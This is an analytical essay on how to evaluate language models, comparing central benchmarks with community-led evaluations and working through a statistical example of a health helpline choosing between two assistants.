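Old Arena results also need care because both the models and the prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models, the researchers changed the mix of tasks and retired one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the one they got when all four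 stayed. Arena now publishes a list of retired models and gives rare battles more weight, but weighting can't show how a retired model would have answered the newer questions.

Tests on Hugging Face can become obsolete. According to its announcement, models already score above 94% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the documentation still uses GSM8K as an example benchmark. Dataset owners may also correct wrong answers. Because the dataset version field is optional, a leaderboard can show scores from before and after a correction without distinguishing them. Hugging Face could prevent this by making the field required.

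## Choosing between a central benchmark and evaluation by a community

Most people who consult a leaderboard are trying to make a decision, such as which assistant a clinic should buy. They can rely on a central benchmark, which one organization runs the same way on many systems, or test the systems with the people who will use them.

| | Central benchmark | Community evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | High, if the setup stays the same between releases | Good between systems tested together, poor between communities |
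| Fit to real use | Depends on how closely the tasks resemble the reader's own | Usually good in that setting, unknown elsewhere |
| Cost | High to build, but all readers share the result | Often lower per test, but each community pays again, mostly in people's time |
| Statistical strength | Often hundreds of tasks or more, though the leaders may be too close to separate | Often too few tasks to detect a modest difference |
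| Resistance to being trained for | Weak once the tasks are public, because a high rank is valuable | Better while the tasks are obscure or private |
| Authority to define success | The benchmark's creators | Community members, or those whom the organisers recruited |

A large central test can still fail to separate the best systems. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly resampled the results on SWE-bench Verified to see how stable the ranking was. The top three models took 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the first places. The leading group included thirteen models, so the benchmark gives a buyer little reason to prefer one of them to another.

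Hidden tasks help protect both central benchmarks and community evaluations against tuning. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in a planning contest with 20 teams, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. Teams may have tuned their systems to the public tasks, or the private tasks may have been harder. Suppliers are less likely to tune to a small local test, unless they know that a contract depends on it.

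### The case for standard auditors

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, the May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that traced how companies changed their SWE-bench setups between releases, makes the strongest argument for central testing. Readers still compare the resulting scores, and companies and governments use them to make decisions about safety and deployment. The essay proposes that independent auditors produce every score a company publishes with a new model.

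A developer would give the auditor access to the model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The auditor would use a standard setup, add the developer's own harness on request, and publish both scores on release day. The auditor would be a nonprofit funded by companies, governments and donors, so that it could survive losing any one source, and no company would sit on its board. It could also run one company's private tests on competitors' models, which outsiders can't do now.

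The essay compares this with car safety. Euro NCAP, a European programme, has crash-tested new cars and published ratings since 1997. Manufacturers initially complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, but good ratings increase sales. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. The essay also compares this with accounting. The United States adopted common accounting rules after the Great Depression exposed misleading company reports, and in 2002, after more scandals, it created a public board to oversee auditors.

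Both comparisons support independent measurement, but they help less with deciding what to measure. Everyone agrees that people should survive a car crash, but a patient, a nurse and a hospital manager may want different things from a health assistant. The timetable is also optimistic, since METR's time-horizon measurement alone takes one to two weeks. Still, the proposal would remove much of the confusion that developers' own scores now cause. Large buyers could speed its adoption by refusing to sign contracts for models that no outsider has tested.

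### Measuring the wrong thing precisely

The best objection to central testing is that a standard test can be precise, fair to every company and still irrelevant. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but the rankings from safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly.

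The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. A company might therefore improve that score just by making its model better at reasoning. Recent commercial releases often report no other bias score. If an independent auditor ran BBQ flawlessly on every new model, the scores would be comparable but might still reveal little about bias. Two tests can also define bias in different but reasonable ways, so weak agreement between them doesn't prove that either is bad. In that case, a central body would have to choose one definition for everyone.

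*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a study in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and said what the condition might be and what to do about it. The study randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or any other source they liked. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who chose their own source. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

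The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at getting people to supply details they left out. But adding thousands of exam questions would only have made the 94.9% figure more precise, without bringing it closer to what people achieved.

This objection is stronger against exam questions than against central testing. An auditor could also recruit 1,298 people and publish the results for every major model, though it couldn't recruit the callers of every helpline. Before adopting a test, it could require evidence that the test measures what it should, perhaps using the checklist from *Measuring what Matters*, which reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks.

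### The case for communities

The Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign's *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible* (2025), a short essay from Brown University, makes the same complaint about benchmarks but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a cycle in which companies announce record scores and researchers criticise the tests and build new ones, while nobody learns how the finished products affect the people who use them. It argues that evaluators should begin with who those people are and what they are trying to do, and should work with local organisations and experts. Its examples are tests of voting information, journalism and legal analysis, where a correct answer depends on local law or professional practice.

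A community can also conclude from its own evaluation that it doesn't need a language model, which a leaderboard can't show because it only ranks models. For example, a helpline that tests an assistant alongside its current service may find that callers do better with a nurse and a printed list of clinics.

Speech recognition shows why it matters who defines success. The usual measure, word error rate, compares a system's transcript with a reference transcript. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people who stutter wanted control over whether a transcript kept their repetitions and pauses. In another study, people with aphasia, a language disorder, preferred to have such things removed. If the reference leaves out repetitions, a system that records them faithfully gets a worse score. Which transcript is right depends on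 what the speaker wants, so more data won't settle the question.

### Too small or too particular

The Brown essay says its own methods "might not scale or generalize", which is the best objection to them. Results from a small set of local questions, for example, are hard to generalize. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested models' knowledge of Indian culture with 46 questions that people with local expertise had checked, and asked each one 120 times. The Indian model Sarvam-M scored 79%, and the general model its developers built it from scored 81%. The study reports the difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to about one question, and repeating the same 46 questions can't show how either model would do on different ones.

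Local tests can be large. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases drawn at random from a pool of 5,107. Physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and suitability to the setting, among other things, without knowing who had written them. The evaluation was as careful as most central benchmarks, but it required money for the cases and the physicians' time.

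A larger sample doesn't make a local result apply elsewhere. Other communities can copy the steps behind a test like Samiksha, the Indian health benchmark, but they can't assume that its scores hold for them. How much this matters depends on the decision. A helpline choosing an assistant for its own callers needs only enough tasks to tell the candidates apart. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to sell nationwide needs evidence that covers many communities.

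### Mixed designs

One way to combine the approaches is to give every community the same core tasks and let each add its own module. The closest working example is CALAMITA, an Italian project that Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) describe in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*. More than 80 people from 31 institutions, including journalists and publishers, contributed 22 sets of tasks. One team then ran four open models on all of them with common settings and returned the scores, logs and outputs, so contributors didn't need a supercomputer or the skill to use one.

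The project found that ANITA-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B adapted to Italian, did worse than the original in six of eight areas, including language skills. Someone who chose it for its Italian training would probably have made a mistake.

CALAMITA also has problems that running the tests centrally can't fix. The groups chose different scoring measures, so Nissim and colleagues decided that a single overall score would be meaningless. Most contributors were researchers, so ordinary users had little say. In the next round, each group will also have to supply a smaller private set of tasks so the team can look for signs that a model has seen the public ones.

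A group of health helplines could share 300 questions on emergencies and medicines, and each helpline could add 200 of its own. They could compare scores on the shared questions but would have to report scores on their own questions separately. It would be sensible to add each helpline's questions gradually. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, simulated the spread of benchmarks and found that new benchmarks make the leading few less dominant, but that a rapid influx can make coordination harder for a time.

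*Fluent but Foreign* proposes a different mixture, "thick × wide", in which a small group of local people examines a system in depth and national surveys show whether the system's answers reflect the views of the wider population. Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian and six general models with survey answers from India and the United States, and found that the Indian models were no closer to Indian opinion than the general ones. They also had 115 Indians write short essays, most of them with AI suggestions, which revealed problems that the opinion surveys could not have. For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, and when one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, the model proposed a barbecue, an American custom.

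The researchers chose the essay topics and judged the suggestions themselves, so the community workshops they propose remain a recommendation. The surveys are also limited, because they can show that a model's answers differ from the public's but not whether they should match. For example, 53% of Indian respondents said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern, while Sarvam-M almost always answered "very bad".

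Teleki and colleagues want evaluators to pair every aggregate score with at least one evaluation led by the affected community. The community would decide what counts as evidence and success, and help interpret the results. The evaluation might be a close study of a few people whose needs are unusual, such as someone who speaks through a device and has several disabilities. The researchers would keep the scores, but they worry that once developers aim for a single score, it stops being a good measure of what people need.

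Their September 2026 paper offers this as an early idea, without testing it. It also leaves open what to do when one system has the better aggregate score but the community prefers another. Such disagreements are likely to be common, so decision-makers need a rule for them in advance.

### A helpline chooses between two assistants

Suppose a health helpline is choosing between assistants A and B. On a central medical benchmark of 1,000 questions, A scores 84% and B scores 80%. The helpline's nurses and callers have also written 200 local tasks. Raters who don't know which assistant wrote which answer pass 61% of A's answers and 70% of B's.

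Averaging the two tests would be a mistake. With equal weights, B wins by 75% to 72.5%, but A wins if the central benchmark gets more than 69% of the weight. The important question is how closely each test resembles the helpline's work, and an average would hide it. The local tasks resemble that work more, so the helpline should first check whether B's lead on them could be due to chance.

If the two scores came from independent samples of n tasks each, the 95% interval for the difference would be:

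(p<sub>B</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>) ± 1.96 × √(p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)/n + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/n)

Here p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> are the pass rates, 0.61 and 0.70. With 200 tasks, the interval runs from −0.3 to 18.3 points. It just includes zero, so the assistants may be equally good. With 400 tasks and the same pass rates, it would run from 2.4 to 15.6 points.

The helpline may not need to write another 200 tasks, because it gave both assistants the same ones. On a shared test, much of the effect of hard questions cancels in the difference between the scores:

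Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the assistants tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 106 | 16 |
| **A fails** | 34 | 44 |

The two assistants got the same result on 150 tasks. B's lead comes from the other 50, of which B passed 34 and A passed 16. The variance of the difference on a single task is 50/200 − 0.09², or 0.242, instead of the 0.448 that independent samples would give. The interval shrinks to between 2.2 and 15.8 points, almost as narrow as the independent calculation would give with 400 tasks.

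This amount of narrowing is typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, roughly half of what the independent calculation gives. But the interval would widen if A were good at exactly the tasks that B failed, because the covariance would then be negative.

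Averaging several answers to each question can narrow the interval further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the difference between two models must typically reach 11 points to be significant with independent samples, 8 points with paired results, and 2 to 4 points with paired results averaged over many answers. For the helpline, extra answers are easy to generate, but someone has to rate them.

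B is probably the better assistant for these tasks. Before signing a contract, the helpline should read the 16 tasks that only A passed. If most of them concern chest pain or overdoses, B's higher total is a poor reason to choose it. The helpline should also check that the mix of tasks resembles its calls, since 50 questions about diet would distort the score if callers rarely ask about it.

Two hundred tasks are too few to rule out rare but dangerous advice. Even if raters found no dangerous answers from B, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks), or up to 150 dangerous answers a month at 10,000 questions. A central evaluator with thousands of emergency questions can help far more with this problem than another local workshop. Neither test shows what callers will do with the advice, so the helpline also needs a supervised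 trial with real callers.

### A decision procedure

The following steps suit most decisions, including the helpline's.

1. The organisation making the decision writes down what the system must do and which failures would rule it out. Future users help to write both lists.
2. An outside evaluator runs standard tests for dangers that matter everywhere. Any system that falls below the minimum drops out, however popular it is with users.
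3. The remaining systems attempt the same local tasks, and community members rate the answers without knowing which system produced them.
4. Someone with statistical training calculates the paired interval. If the lead could easily be chance, the organisation adds tasks. If the lead is too small to matter, it chooses by cost.
5. Users try the chosen system under supervision before the organisation relies on it.

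If the central and local results disagree, the central danger tests can exclude a system, and the local tasks decide among those that remain.

| Decision | Developer | Outside evaluator | User community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Tests the candidate versions and fixes faults | Repeats the main standard tests and runs its own danger tests, with enough access to do so | Names harms that the standard tests miss and supplies private tasks for the evaluator to run |
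| Buying a system | Discloses the exact version, settings and price, and takes no part in scoring | Runs all candidates on the same tasks and budget, and calculates the uncertainty | Writes the local tasks, sets the criteria and rates the answers |
| Deploying it locally | Gives notice before changing the model | Checks a sample of the ratings and reruns a fixed set of tasks after each change | Takes part in the trial, reports failures and can demand a pause |

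When an evaluation is meant to inform a purchase, the evaluator should normally test each product in its own harness and, following OpenAI's guidance, label the result as a comparison of systems.

The developer decides on release, within the limits of the law, the buyer decides on purchase, and the organisation that runs the service decides on deployment. A small helpline may not be able to pay an outside evaluator, but it could share one with other helplines or ask a university group to check its calculations. It shouldn't let the supplier write the local tasks or rate the answers, even if the supplier offers to do it for free.
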